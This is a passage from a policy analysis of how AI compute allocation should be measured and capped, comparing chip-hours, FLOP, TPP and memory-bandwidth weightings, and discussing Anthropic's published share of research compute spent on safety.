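Dean and Larsen propose to limit the capabilities share once the reports exist. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

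How strongly such a cap slows research depends on how much research depends on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities work takes 66% of compute, including the customer output used for training. Cutting that to 15%, with total compute and labour unchanged, would reduce the rate of progress to about 51% of its previous level. If the company then doubled the number of experiments it could run per chip-hour, the rate would recover to about 70%. The model is simple, and AI, which uses compute, now does part of the labour. Still, the example gives a rough idea of how much software improvements could weaken a cap set in chip-hours.

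### Converting one chip into another

Companies use many types of chip, so adding up plain hours would treat an old chip and a new one as equal. Dean and Larsen therefore convert each chip's hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents:

weighted hours = hours × conversion ratio.

The company adds up the weighted hours for each purpose and publishes the ratios with the results. The obvious ratio is the chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by the H100's. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier projection by Dean, calls processing performance most relevant to training but also "a strong proxy" for inference.

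For decode, it can be a very weak one. The H20 has 2,368 TPP and the H200 has 15,832, so with weights based on TPP, 1,000 H20-hours equal

1,000 × 2,368 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 150 H200-hours.

Their memory bandwidths are 4.0 and 4.8 TB/s, so with weights based on bandwidth, the same hours equal

1,000 × 4.0 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 830 H200-hours.

Neither ratio is right for all work. Based on the minimum times for the 30-billion-parameter model, 1,000 H20-hours do as much as:

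| Work | H200-hours |
|---|---|
| Reading long prompts | 150 |
| Decode, 206 short texts at once | 150 |
| Decode, as many texts of 32,000 tokens as fit in memory | 480 |
| Decode, one short text | 830 |

The weight given to each chip's hours can change the share of compute a company reports for research. Suppose a company uses 10,000 H200-hours for research and 10,000 H20-hours to serve customers. Research accounts for 87% of its compute if the hours are weighted by total processing performance (TPP), but 55% if they are weighted by memory bandwidth.

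The problem also affects chips that weren't designed around export controls. TPP weights don't reflect the H200's advantage over the H100 in decode, because the H200 is, as IFP describes it, essentially an H100 with more memory.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents an Epoch AI index that rates chips for inference by their memory and their communication with other chips as well as their arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, across the industry, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Inference capacity per unit of arithmetic therefore rose by about 77%, so a company whose chips changed in the same way could have run far more agents without increasing its total arithmetic-weighted hours.

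Bandwidth weights based on separate high-bandwidth memory stacks would not work for every chip. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that some chips, such as those from Groq and Cerebras, build memory directly into the processor instead.

A regulator could also base the ratios on measured speed. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference* explains that its benchmark tests complete serving systems because peak specifications alone can't describe their performance. Measured ratios would be more realistic for the tested models, but like export limits based on measured speed, they would depend on the software.

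### Anthropic's published shares

Anthropic has already voluntarily published how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). It also covers how much of the company's AI research AI performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

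Anthropic gives its allocation to safety research as a percentage of its research and development compute. The figure was about 6% for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. News reports differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes it as safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute.

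IT之家 reports that the 6% is a conservative estimate because it excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute for safety classifiers. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage doesn't reflect the company's whole safety effort.

This figure can be compared with another company's only if both are shares of the same total. In Dean and Larsen's example, "other research" is 4% of all compute but about 6% of research compute.

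It would also require the same unit, because a percentage of compute depends on how compute is measured. Suppose safety research were mostly decode at 3% utilisation, and the other research were training at 40%. If safety research used 6% of the chip-hours, it would use only about 0.5% of the FLOP. If it used 6% of the FLOP, it would use about 46% of the chip-hours. Real research is more mixed than this, so the true difference is probably smaller. But a company that promised a fixed share of its compute for safety could keep that promise with very different numbers of chips, depending on the unit.

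### One unit or two

A rough unit can work well if companies apply it consistently. Suppose weighting by TPP overstates a company's research share by ten percentage points. The error will be about as large next month if the company's chips and kinds of work stay the same, so a real fall in the share will still be visible. A single unit is also easier to write into a rule, and it leaves companies less room to choose the most flattering figure.

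Consistency helps less when the kind of work changes. Suppose a laboratory moves 10,000 chip-hours a month from ordinary training at 40% utilisation to generating answers for reinforcement learning at 3%. The FLOP those chips perform would fall by more than 90%, which looks like a slowdown, even though the chips are still improving the laboratory's models. Chip-hours would correctly show no change in the resources used.

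Reporting two weighted totals would show when the choice of weights matters. Dean and Larsen's log already records the type of chip and the hours, so a company could calculate one total with TPP weights and another with bandwidth weights without measuring anything new. If research took 66% of one total and 64% of the other, readers could ignore the difference, but if the figures were 87% and 55%, a regulator would need to examine the kinds of work that produced them. A cap could also require the company to stay within the limit on both measures, much as the January 2026 export rule sets limits on both TPP and bandwidth.

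Chip-hours and FLOP are also useful together because they give the utilisation. If a team's chip-hours stayed constant while its FLOP tripled, a regulator would know that the team's software or type of work had changed, and could check whether the limit needed adjusting. For now, the developer would have to supply the FLOP figure, but it would only need to be accurate enough to detect large changes.

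Chip-hours seem the best main unit for most inference and research budgets, because cloud companies already record them and because they include the time chips spend waiting and moving data to and from memory. Companies should also publish the unconverted hours for each type of chip, so that anyone who disagrees with the ratios used to convert between types can recalculate the totals. A regulator could fix these ratios for a year at a time, which would keep monthly figures comparable and still allow for new chips.
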